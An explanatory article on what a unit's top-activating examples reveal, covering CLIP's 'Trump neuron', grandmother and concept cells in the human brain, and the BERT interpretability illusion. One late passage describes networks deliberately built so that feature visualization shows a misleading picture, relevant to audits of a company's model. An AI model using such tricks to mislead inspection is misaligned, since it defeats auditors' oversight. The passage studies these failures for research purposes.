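# Strongest Responses and Distributed Codes as Evidence for What a Neural Network Represents

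## What a strong response might show

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple elements, each of which computes one number from the numbers it receives. Training sets the strengths of the connections between them. Engineers don't decide what each element is for, so researchers have to find out afterwards. They usually collect the inputs that produce an element's largest outputs and name the element after what those inputs have in common. Neuroscientists make the same inference about brain cells, and they have argued for more than half a century about how much it can establish. Here, *unit* means a biological neuron, an artificial neuron, or a feature that a second network has learned to extract from the first.

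*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes one such unit in CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained to match images from the internet with their captions. The unit responded strongly to Donald Trump in photographs, caricatures and effigies, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The researchers gathered about 650 images that activated the unit to different degrees and labelled them by hand. Of the images that activated it more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. Pictures of his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon also activated it, but less strongly.

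The researchers called this a Trump neuron, and it is natural to go on to say "this network represents Donald Trump". That sentence can mean at least five different things, and the pictures that activate the neuron most strongly support some of them much better than others.

### Units, activations and top examples

An artificial unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given input, the counterpart of a brain cell's firing rate. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which a unit receives 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from three units in the previous layer, through connections with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The ReLU function then turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. Many image networks repeat the same calculation at every position in the image, and researchers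 usually count all the repeats as one unit.

To find a unit's *strongest responses*, a researcher runs a large dataset through the network, sorts the inputs by the activation they produce, and looks at the top few dozen. All the non-zero responses further down are *weak responses*, and they make up most of the unit's activity by count. A second technique, feature visualization, does without the dataset. It starts from an arbitrary image and adjusts it step by step to raise the activation, in search of

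$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\| = \rho} h(\theta, x),$$

where $h$ is the unit's activation, $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and the constraint keeps the size of the input fixed. Goh's team used both techniques on CLIP.

People now label units on a large scale. *The Residual Stream* (2026), the blog of Neuronpedia, a public website for looking up units, announced in November that the site included 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million explanations from its community.

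### Three kinds of code

Whether "Trump neuron" is a good name depends on how the whole network encodes people. The simplest scheme uses one unit for each item. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation, and most later writers call it a *localist* code. In a *distributed* code, a pattern over many units identifies each item, and each unit takes part in many patterns. In a *sparse* code, each item activates a small share of the units, and each unit responds to a small share of the items. The Scholarpedia article *Sparse coding* defines sparseness as the average fraction of units that are strongly active at once, which can range from near 0 to about a half. A code that uses a few units per item is therefore both sparse and distributed.

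Suppose that six units have to tell six people and characters apart. In this invented example 1 means active and 0 means silent.

| Item | Localist: unit 1 | Localist: units 2–6 | Sparse: unit 1 | Sparse: units 2–6 | Dense: unit 1 | Dense: units 2–6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 1 | 00000 | 1 | 10000 | 1 | 10100 |
| Barack Obama | 0 | 10000 | 0 | 11000 | 0 | 11001 |
| Lady Gaga | 0 | 01000 | 0 | 01100 | 0 | 10110 |
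| Spider-Man | 0 | 00100 | 0 | 00110 | 0 | 01011 |
| Mike Pence | 0 | 00010 | 1 | 00001 | 1 | 01010 |
| Jesus Christ | 0 | 00001 | 0 | 00011 | 1 | 00101 |

If a researcher records only unit 1 and shows only the first four items, the unit is active for Trump and silent for the others under all three codes. A picture of Pence would distinguish the localist code from the other two, and a picture of Jesus would distinguish the sparse code from the dense one, but nobody knows in advance which picture is missing from the test.

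Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, make this point in reply to the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had argued that highly selective brain cells favour localist theories. They discuss a study of 850 cells in the temporal lobe, in which a single cell responded strongly to one face out of 27 and weakly to one other. If the remaining cells code for faces outside the test set, as a localist could say, then the selective cell might have responded to some of those faces too. Plaut and McClelland conclude that an experimenter who hasn't tested a cell on everything can only estimate how sparse its responses are within the sample.

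Real activations also vary in degree, so the codes are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. In one well-known localist model of reading, which has a dedicated unit for each word, the input "blur" partly activates the unit for "blue". So CLIP's weaker response to Pence does not by itself rule out a unit dedicated to Trump. Whether a code is localist also depends on the set of things being represented. For example, the reading model's letter units are localist for letters but distributed for words.

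Limited capacity is a good reason for a network not to use a localist code, at least for most of what it represents. Földiák points out in *Sparse coding in the primate cortex* that a localist code can represent only as many items as it has units. Six units can represent six items if one unit is active for each item, 15 if two are active, and 20 if three are. In Földiák's comparison, dense codes have the largest capacity, but learning is slow and they can represent only one item at a time. Localist codes allow very fast learning but no generalization, and sparse codes fall in between. CLIP seems to mix the schemes. Goh and colleagues report that the models have no dedicated unit for the vast majority of people they recognize, and represent them with combinations of units instead.

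### Grandmother cells and their critics

Neuroscientists debated this question before neural network researchers did. In 1940 the physiologist Charles Sherrington considered whether the nervous system might converge on one master cell, but preferred "a million-fold democracy whose each unit is a cell". The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski took the other side in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more complex shapes, and Konorski extrapolated that the top of the hierarchy should contain "gnostic" units for faces, hands, places and other whole objects. He also drew on patients and monkeys that had lost particular kinds of recognition after damage to particular parts of the cortex.

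*Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1969. In the tale, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, however she appears, and destroys all of them in the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Afterwards Portnoy remembers the blintzes on Thursday nights but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. The surgeon could learn what the cells respond to by recording from them, but had to destroy them to learn what Portnoy needed them for.

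Horace Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) is the most careful early statement of the single-cell view. One of its five "dogmas" is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Barlow thought one cell was too few to represent something as rich as a percept, so he proposed a small group of "cardinal" cells. Supporters of population coding think the information is in the pattern of activity across a larger group. One cell might respond to a grandmother's wrinkles, another to white hair, and another to several different old women, and only the combination would identify her. Gross notes that even the most selective face cells in monkeys usually respond, more weakly, to a variety of faces, which fits the population view.

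Part of the dispute was over what "grandmother cell" meant. Critics often attacked the idea of exactly one cell per grandmother, though Konorski and Lettvin both had many in mind. Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, complains that supporters always held a more plausible version, limited to familiar items. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, finds the term unclear because researchers did not settle whether such a cell should respond to *my* grandmother or to any grandmother, or whether her voice and perfume should count along with her face. The debate later revived after recordings in human patients of concept cells, which respond to one person across different pictures and the written name.

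### Complications and tools

Some units respond to several apparently unrelated things, so no single label fits them. Researchers call these units *polysemantic*. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has units by giving the concepts overlapping directions. A direction is a weighted combination of units, so one unit can contribute to many concepts. Researchers disagree about whether superposition explains polysemantic units.

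A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to undo the overlap by rewriting a layer's activations $a$ as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, $a \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$. Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and most of the strengths $f_i$ are zero for any one input. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers turned to such methods because concepts need not correspond to individual neurons. People usually name the features by their strongest responses too, so a sparse autoencoder changes which units need labels but doesn't solve the problem of labelling them.

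*Ablation* means switching off a unit, or some of its responses, and comparing the network's behaviour before and after. Setting the activation to zero is the simplest way. In Jerome Lettvin's story, a surgeon does something similar when he removes the "mother cells" from Portnoy's brain, but a researcher can reverse the ablation of a network.

A *linear probe* is a weighted sum of many units' activations, with weights fitted on labelled examples so that a high total indicates that a concept is present. It can detect information that no single unit carries. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

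### Five claims about one unit

"This network represents Donald Trump" could stand for any of the following.

- **Response:** pictures of Trump drive this unit strongly.
- **Selectivity:** when the unit responds strongly, the picture concerns Trump.
- **Coverage:** when the picture concerns Trump, the unit responds, so its silence means that he is absent.
- **Localisation:** the network holds the concept of Trump in this unit or a few like it, and not across many.
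- **Use:** the network's behaviour depends on this unit's response.

A unit can respond strongly to pictures of Trump without being selective for them. Suppose a football mascot drove the unit just as hard, but the dataset held ten thousand pictures of Trump and five of the mascot. The top few dozen examples could easily all be Trump. Goh and colleagues guarded against this by labelling images across the whole range of activation. Their figure of over 90% is real evidence of selectivity, but it applies only above a high threshold. It also counts images related to Trump, including hats and slogans, so the unit may track a topic more than a man. The researchers lean towards this interpretation and compare such units to the topic features of language models.

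Selectivity and coverage are easy to confuse because they are conditional probabilities with the terms swapped. Selectivity is $P(\text{Trump} \mid \text{strong response})$ and coverage is $P(\text{response} \mid \text{Trump})$. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 pictures of Trump, and the unit responds to 100 pictures in all, 95 of them of Trump. Selectivity is then 95% and coverage 9.5%. Anyone who took no response to mean that a picture didn't show Trump would miss about nine in ten of the pictures of him. Some brain cells are also selective without full coverage. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, discuss recordings from 219 cells in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex while the animal sorted pictures into trees and non-trees. Some cells responded to only one of the two categories, but none of those cells responded to every example of its category.

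To measure coverage, a researcher has to collect examples of the concept and check how the unit responds to them, whereas a list of top examples starts from the unit. Goh's team did a little of this when they searched the web for photographs of named politicians and others speaking at a microphone and compared the activations. But they kept only photographs with a clear view of the face, and a unit is most likely to fail to respond to the ones they excluded.

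Even if a unit responds to every picture of Trump, the concept may still be spread over many units. Others that respond to American politics, blond hair or men in suits could jointly identify him, and the network might recognize him perfectly well without the Trump unit. Simon Thorpe suggests in *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* that highly localist and highly distributed coding could exist side by side in the same part of the cortex. If so, finding a dedicated cell would reveal little about whether the concept is also held elsewhere. The converse error, concluding that a network doesn't represent a concept because no unit is dedicated to it, is just as easy to make. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the CLIP work, reports that the model can often recognize that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even which neighbourhood, although the researchers looked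 for a San Francisco unit and never found one.

Localisation does not guarantee use either. Even if CLIP's last layer held Trump's identity in this unit alone, a tool built on that layer to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes might give the unit a weight of zero. Thomas and French imagine a more extreme case, in which a machine that serves food according to a customer's medical readings has an extra output wired to a small lamp. The lamp turns green when, and only when, salad is coming, but unplugging it would not change what the machine serves. They call brain cells of this sort "dead-end" grandmother cells. Because the information in their example is also spread over other units, the extra output shows selectivity and coverage without use or localisation.

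The five claims do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before it. For example, a network's behaviour can depend on a unit that is neither selective nor the only unit representing any concept, and in a distributed code this should be normal.

A list of top examples directly establishes the response claim, because it records what drove the unit. It also gives some support to selectivity, to the extent that the dataset is broad and the threshold high. Coverage requires a separate collection of the concept's instances, including difficult ones. Localisation requires measurements of the other units, and use requires an intervention such as ablation. Olah and colleagues assembled seven kinds of evidence to argue that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves, a far simpler task than detecting a president. Top examples were one kind. The others included synthetic curves, rotated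 images, the weights into and out of the units, and a set of handwritten weights that largely reproduced the units' behaviour. Even then, they could not exclude a rare second stimulus that also made the units respond.

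## Checking how a selective cell was found: concept cells in the human brain

The recordings that revived the grandmother cell debate come from people with severe epilepsy. When drugs fail, surgeons may remove the tissue where the seizures start. They sometimes leave electrodes deep in the brain for a week or more to find it. Fine wires at the tip of each electrode can record the activity of individual cells, so researchers ask patients to look at pictures while the electrodes are in place. Many of the electrodes end in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is important for memory.

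Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) published the best-known results in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. A cell in one patient's hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly to anything else. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name. People who mention the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" usually leave out how researchers found it, but how much we can conclude from its response depends on that search.

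### From a hundred pictures to one cell

The 2005 team worked in four steps.

1. In a morning screening session, the patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the team chose after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times, for one second. To keep patients attentive, the team had them press a key to indicate whether the picture contained a human face.
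2. A program sorted the recorded electrical spikes by shape. The researchers called a group of spikes a single unit if it seemed to come from one cell, and a multi-unit if it seemed to mix several neighbouring cells.
3. For each unit and picture, they took the median number of spikes over the six showings, between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared. They counted a response if this number was at least two and exceeded the unit's average baseline by five standard deviations.
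4. In a second session, usually soon afterwards, the patient saw three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had produced a response, mixed with other pictures. If there were too few responses, the team used the pictures that had come closest.

Over 21 sessions with eight patients, the team recorded 993 units, 343 of them single units. In the second sessions, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures shown.

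The team then tested whether a unit's responses followed a particular person or thing across different pictures, which they called invariance. They lowered the response threshold step by step and plotted the share of the person's pictures that passed it against the share of other pictures that passed it. The area under this curve is

$$A = P(r_{\text{person}} > r_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(r_{\text{person}} = r_{\text{other}}),$$

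where $r_{\text{person}}$ and $r_{\text{other}}$ are the unit's responses to a random picture of the person and a random other picture. A unit that doesn't distinguish them scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The team repeated the calculation for 99 random sets containing the same number of pictures, and called the unit invariant if the real set beat all 99. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed, with a median area of 0.94. They included 38 units for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for food.

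The Aniston unit scored 1.00, so some threshold separated all seven photographs of her from the other pictures in the session. Within that set of 87 pictures, this is evidence of both selectivity and coverage. But the researchers counted photographs of Aniston with Brad Pitt among the "other" pictures, and the unit did not respond to those. Had they counted them as pictures of Aniston, the unit would not have covered all the pictures of her. In another case, the choice of categories favours the abstract interpretation. One multi-unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The researchers treated the two buildings as one item, which seems reasonable if the question is what the patient recognized.

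Names are a harder test than photographs, because a written name looks nothing like a face. The researchers included names in 18 of the 21 sessions. Eight of the 132 responsive units responded to an individual and to that individual's name, but to no other name. These are the most striking cells, and later papers usually call them concept cells, but they were under 1% of the units recorded.

### What the search builds in

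The second session is a good test of whether a unit responds to the same person in different pictures, but it is a bad way to estimate what share of all people and things the unit responds to, because the researchers chose pictures of things that had already made some unit respond. In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, Collins and Jin imagine three cells that each respond to a different person and no one else. If all three people appear in the screening, and the second session consists of equal numbers of pictures of them, each cell will respond to a third of the pictures, even though it responds to only one of the people the patient knows.

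Screening alone also gives a distorted sample, because researchers follow up only the cells that respond. A cell that responds to one item in 1,000 has about a 9.5% chance ($1 - 0.999^{100}$) of responding to at least one of 100 unrelated pictures. If it does respond, it will nearly always be to a single picture, so it will seem to respond to 1% of items, ten times the true rate.

This effect is large in real data. *Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) tabulates results from a later experiment by Florian Mormann and colleagues, in which patients saw about 97 pictures per session. Of 1,194 units in the hippocampus, 1,019 responded to no picture, 113 to one, 30 to two, and 32 to three or more. The 175 responsive units responded to an average of 1.8% of the pictures, about seven times the average of 0.26% for all units.

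A silent cell is even harder to interpret. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) note in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons* that any of their unresponsive units might have been a concept cell if the patient had seen the right concept. A cell that responds to none of a hundred pictures also may not be very selective. If all response rates were equally likely beforehand, there would still be a 5% chance that the cell responds to more than 2.9% of items. For someone who recognizes 10,000 things, 2.9% is about 290 of them.

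### The sampling argument

Even so, responses are far too common for the simplest grandmother cell theory. Suppose that $m$ cells out of $N$ respond to each item, and that researchers record $n$ cells at random while showing $p$ different items. The expected number of hits, meaning pairs of a recorded cell and a picture that drives it, is

$$E = \frac{p \, n \, m}{N}.$$

*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) puts $N$ at around a billion for both sides of the brain together. If there were exactly one cell per item, recording 1,000 cells with 100 pictures would yield an expected $100 \times 1{,}000 / 10^9 = 0.0001$ hits, or one hit per 10,000 experiments. The 2005 team found 132 responsive units in eight patients. The choice of familiar pictures can't explain the gap, because the calculation already assumes that every picture has its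 cell.

So each item must activate many cells. At the hippocampal rate of 0.26%, a typical picture would activate about 2.6 million cells in a billion. This rules out the idea of one cell per grandmother, but not Konorski's and Lettvin's versions, which allowed many cells for each item. Under those versions, 2.6 million cells could respond to Jennifer Aniston and to nothing else.

Ruling that out requires knowing how many items the cells have to share. If a person knows $U$ items and the average cell responds to a fraction $a$ of them, then the average item activates $aN$ cells and the average cell responds to $aU$ items. If every item had 2.6 million cells of its own, a billion cells would have room for only about 385 items, and most people can recognize more than that. Quian Quiroga and colleagues made an informal version of this argument in their original paper. They had easily found effective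 pictures within half an hour, which they took as a sign that each cell might represent more than one class of images, and they declined to call their units grandmother cells.

### How many items each cell responds to

Waydo and colleagues, who included several of the 2005 team, turned the argument into an estimate. They used 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients, and assumed that all cells share one value of $a$. For a single cell that responds to $s$ of $S$ pictures, their method starts with all values of $a$ equally likely and gives the probability density

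$$f(a \mid s) = (S+1)\binom{S}{s} a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}.$$

They extended it to whole sessions so that silent cells counted too. With the five-standard-deviation threshold, the average estimate of $a$ was 0.54%, and they concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, 0.54% means that each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them and each object activates about five million cells.

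The estimate rose to 1.2% when Waydo and colleagues lowered the threshold to three standard deviations. It would be too low if some recorded cells had nothing to do with objects, and leaving out half of the unresponsive units raised it to 0.9%. But the researchers thought the larger errors made it too high. Patients saw things they knew well, which may evoke more responses than less familiar things. Electrodes also miss cells that never fire during a session. The researchers typically identified one to five units per electrode, although 120 to 140 cells may lie within range of a comparable electrode in the hippocampus. They therefore treated their estimate as an upper bound.

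I leave the size of $U$ off this list because the paper already discusses it. The cells might signal that something is recent or familiar, and so track perhaps a few hundred current items instead of everything the patient can recognize. A cell with $a = 0.54\%$ would then respond to only one item or a few.

The model also fits the number of pictures that drew a response better than the number of units that responded. At 0.54%, it predicts that about 16 units in a typical session would respond to about 18 pictures between them. The actual averages were 7.9 units and 16.4 pictures. Each responding unit therefore responded to more pictures on average than the model predicts, as one would expect if cells differ greatly in how selective they are.

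Collins and Jin therefore fitted two populations to the 2005 results. In their fit, about 5% of cells belonged to a distributed population that responds to 4% of items, and the other 95% responded to only 0.023%. They then allowed for cells the electrodes had missed, about 30 for every one detected. That lowered the sparse population's rate to around one item in 100,000, low enough for each cell to stand for a single person or memory. They also argued that a grandmother cell system would need a distributed population to supply its input, so they expected to find both kinds together.

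The first fit depends on a misreading of the 2005 paper. Collins and Jin took 51 to be the number of units that responded to exactly one picture in the screening sessions. It is actually the number of units that passed the invariance test in the second sessions, and eight of those responded to two different individuals or to an individual and an object. The error is important because the evidence for a separate sparse population was an excess of units with exactly one response.

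The later counts from Mormann's experiment allow a proper test. Magyar and Collins found that a single response rate for all cells fits these counts extremely badly. A model with two populations of cells fits well in the hippocampus, where 6% of cells responded to 2.6% of items and 94% to 0.1%, and in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, but the fit is worse in the amygdala and poor in the parahippocampal cortex. Magyar (2015), in *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity*, then replaced the two populations with one continuous, highly skewed distribution, which fitted all four regions with two adjustable parameters instead of three. Response rates must therefore vary enormously between cells to explain the counts, but the cells need not be of two distinct kinds.

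The table converts these estimates into items per cell for someone who recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things.

| Analysis | Share of items a cell responds to | Items per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Waydo and colleagues, one rate for all cells | 0.54% | 54–162 |
| Collins and Jin, sparse 95%, before allowing for missed cells | 0.023% | 2–7 |
| Magyar and Collins, hippocampus, sparse 94% | 0.1% | 10–30 |
| Magyar and Collins, hippocampus, other 6% | 2.6% | 260–780 |
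| Magyar, hippocampus, average over all cells | 0.16% | 16–48 |

None of the estimates based on detected cells is as low as one item per cell. An estimate that low requires either a large correction for undetected cells, about which the recordings contain no direct information, or a much smaller total number of items. In the two-population model, nearly all the units that respond to two or more pictures come from the small, less selective group, so the cells that researchers find easiest to study are also the least typical.

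### A study that found almost no concept cells

Valdez, Papesh and colleagues (2015) got a very different result in *Distributed Representation of Visual Objects by Single Neurons in the Human Brain*. Patients saw four versions of each concept, six times each, and decided whether it was a person or an animal or landmark. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons coded for several objects and 18% for only one. In the amygdala, the figures were 30% and 19%. According to a university press release, *Visual objects are represented by a distributed network in the human brain* (Medical Xpress, 2015), most of the active neurons responded to several concepts, often unrelated ones. Only one of the 1,532 recorded neurons behaved like the concept cells of earlier studies.

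The researchers suggested that repetition explains the difference. Their patients saw each picture six times, whereas patients in some earlier studies saw the same picture up to 50 times, and memories of particular pictures might make cells more selective. Repetition may explain part of the difference, but the 2005 units were already selective after six showings in the screening session. They responded to 3.1% of pictures in that session and 2.8% in the second, which is not a significant difference.

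Different definitions of a response probably matter too. Valdez and colleagues counted almost half of hippocampal neurons as coding for at least one object, while the 2005 team found responses in only about one unit in seven. Waydo's estimate more than doubled when the threshold fell from five standard deviations to three, and a more lenient criterion will generally reclassify some one-item cells as several-item cells. Whether the smaller responses carry information or are noise is a separate question. The search method also matters, because a team that fills its second session with people who have already made a cell respond should find more concept cells than one that shows everybody a fixed set of concepts. These differences don't make the 2015 result wrong, but "one in 1,532" and "51 in 993" measure different quantities. It is fairer to compare the first figure with the eight units in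 993 that also responded to a name.

### What Bowers and his critics disagree about

Results like these were central to Bowers's 2009 case for localist models. Plaut and McClelland replied to him in 2010, as did Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman, who had both worked on the 2005 study.

Much of the exchange is about definitions. For Bowers, a cell can be dedicated to one person even if there are many such cells and related people activate it more weakly. When the 2005 team denied having found grandmother cells, they were using a stricter definition, under which the neuron must code for only one thing. *An extension of the localist representation theory*, a later defence of grandmother cells, cites a neuron that responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also responded, less strongly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. This could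 be a Winfrey cell under Bowers's definition but not under the stricter one. Further recordings would not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the data and still define the term differently.

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman proposed avoiding the problem by treating localist, sparse and distributed codes as points on a continuum and measuring how sparse each code is. They added that different brain areas may use different codes. Plaut and McClelland's more basic objection was that a localist theory must specify which things get their own unit. This is difficult even for the Aniston unit, which responded to her by herself but not with Pitt. It might stand for Aniston, a particular way of thinking about her, or a remembered episode involving her.

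The disagreement over evidence is about what else a cell would respond to if researchers could test it on everything. One question is how many items it would respond to, and the estimates above favour Bowers's critics, at least for cells that respond often enough to study. The other is whether those items are related. Collins and Jin regard a connection between apparently different items as the real mark of a grandmother-like cell, since the people who share a cell in a distributed code need not be connected. This criterion is good but hard to apply, because someone can find a link between almost any two celebrities after the fact. In a fair test, researchers would fix the measure of relatedness before recording.

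The evidence is mixed on whether the different things one cell responds to are related. Eight of the 51 invariant units in the 2005 study responded to two different things, but six of those were multi-units, so the two responses may have come from two neighbouring cells. Valdez's team reported responses to unrelated concepts. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala and hippocampus*, based on 3,173 neurons, raises another possibility, that a cell responds to objects within one region of a space of high-level visual features. That could explain why a cell responds to several similar-looking objects, but not why it would respond to a written name.

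### What context and memory add

Patients in the 2005 study did the same task throughout, so it could not show whether a cell's response depends on what the patient is trying to do. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) varied the task in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*. Patients read a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?", saw two pictures one after the other, and chose the picture that best answered it. For each session, the researchers used five questions and picked four pictures that had made cells respond in an earlier screening.

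Of 3,109 neurons from 16 patients, 597 distinguished between the pictures, and for 524 of these the question made no significant overall difference. One cell, for example, responded to a biscuit whatever the question was. The other 73 were sensitive to both the picture and the question. One of them responded to a hamburger, but more strongly when the patient had to say which item they had last seen in real life. In all, 200 neurons distinguished between the questions while the patient was looking at the pictures. One of them responded to every picture after "Older?" and to none after the other questions. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train only when the question was which image was brighter.

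A list of effective pictures is a fair description of most picture-selective cells across these five tasks. It would be a bad description of the "Older?" cell, which would look completely unselective in one experiment and silent in another. The counts do not show that cells for content outnumber cells for context, because the team chose the pictures, but not the questions, for their effect on these patients' cells.

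The sleep study by Niediek and colleagues gives the most recent count of concept cells. The team recorded 1,415 units in 17 patients and found 339 that responded to at least one picture. They removed 25 that responded to more than one picture, which left 314 selective units. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name, which was the test for a concept. The other 228 were selective but did not pass that test. In the parahippocampal cortex, only 15 of 123 selective units responded to the name, compared with 40 of 93 in the amygdala.

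These numbers, like the earlier ones, depend on how the pictures were chosen. The morning screening used 100 to 150 pictures, but the researchers defined selectivity by responses in later, shorter sessions. Those sessions used at most 12 pictures, chosen because they had made cells respond. "Responds to exactly one picture" therefore means one of 12 or fewer, and a cell that responded to 5% of everything the patient knew would often meet that description.

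This problem affects the study's evidence about memory less. Patients learned a story that linked the chosen pictures and then told it from memory. Concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their own item reappeared on the screen than before other items did, so they can respond without a picture. During slow-wave sleep that night, pairs of hippocampal concept cells for items in the story fired together more than pairs of comparable unresponsive cells. They did not replay the story in order. Of the 28 hippocampal pairs with a clear firing order, 11 matched the order of the story, which is no better than chance.

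Concept cells seem to matter more for memory than for recognition. They typically respond 300 to 400 milliseconds after a picture appears, and Niediek and colleagues infer that the patient has already recognized it by then. Quian Quiroga and colleagues noted in 2005 that people who have lost parts of both medial temporal lobes can generally still perceive pictures normally. If Lettvin's surgeon had removed concept cells, Portnoy would probably still have seen his mother normally but might have had trouble remembering her visit.

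## Collecting a unit's strongest responses and measuring its selectivity

A patient with electrodes in the hippocampus can look at about a hundred pictures in a session, so neuroscientists have to estimate how a cell would respond to everything else. A researcher studying an artificial network can run millions of inputs and record every unit's response to each. But the researcher still has to choose the inputs, and a list of a few dozen top examples leaves out nearly all the recorded responses.

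### Making the list

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit has a separate activation for each token. To rank whole passages, the researcher first has to reduce each passage's activations to one number, such as the highest activation.

The choice of corpus can determine what a unit seems to mean. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT. Its last layer summarizes a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each position as a neuron. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the ones that most activated it began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle or a record contract. In a sample from online novels, they were about characters taking a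 document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of something. A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

The team then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Two annotators looked at each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a list of top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, but in only 14% of the random selections. Across four corpora, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Both annotators also found a pattern in 82% of the lists of top examples for random directions, which are sums of neurons with arbitrary weights. So a coherent list of top examples is weak evidence that the network uses the unit for anything, because arbitrary mixtures of units produce coherent lists about as often.

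Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this mainly by where BERT places sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentence furthest out in a given direction tends to have similar ones near it, which makes the list look coherent. Each corpus also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ from one corpus to the next. Some of the patterns may have come from the annotators, since one reported 0.56 patterns per list and another 1.6. A few odd sentences also dominated the lists. In the Quora corpus, the most unusual 1% filled 48% of the places, although the illusion persisted when the team removed them.

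Some neurons did track the same thing in all four corpora. The researchers divided each corpus into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from band to band. In each corpus, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. Most of the apparent trends therefore did not hold across the corpora. The experiments used one summary per sentence, mostly from the last layer of one model, so the illusion may be milder for units that respond to individual tokens. Even so, their advice to test an interpretation on several datasets takes little effort to follow.

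Top examples can also mislead if the activations are recorded incorrectly. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed the activations of sparse autoencoder features in the language model GPT-2 on text excerpts stored by Neuronpedia. The median correlation with Neuronpedia's values was 0.978 when the excerpts began with the marker that normally opens a text, but 0.082 when they did not. GPT-2's internal values are abnormally large at the first position, whichever token is there. Without the marker, the first real token took that position and received a median of 84% of the autoencoder's total activation. Top examples from such a run would depend more on which words came first than on what the features respond to.

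### Inputs made to order

Feature visualization avoids the choice of corpus because it synthesizes an image instead of searching for one. But the image may be unlike anything the network normally processes. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks designed to make the method fail, and showed how badly its images can mislead.

The researchers started with an image classifier that had one unit for feathers and another for doughnuts. They trained a small classifier to distinguish photographs from synthesized images with 99.5% accuracy, then used it to wire in a new unit that copied the feather unit for photographs and the doughnut unit for synthesized images. Feature visualization of the new unit produces a doughnut, although in ordinary photographs the unit responds to feathers. Doing this to the whole last layer lowered the network's accuracy only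 from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second method added connections that are inactive for photographs and take over at the much higher activations that synthesized images reach. It gave all 512 units in one layer nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy at all.

Nobody does this to a network by accident, so these experiments matter most for audits in which the company under inspection controls the network. To study an ordinary network, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that synthesized images and photographs produce across the layers of InceptionV1. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the activations for an image synthesized for a class were about as different from those for photographs of that class as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity increased in the last third. A synthesized cat may differ from a photographed one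 in fine texture, but one would expect their activations to match by the layers that respond to parts of objects.

The team also proved a more general result. Suppose someone knows the inputs that activate a unit most and least, and the activations $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ that they produce. Always guessing the value halfway between gives an error of at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

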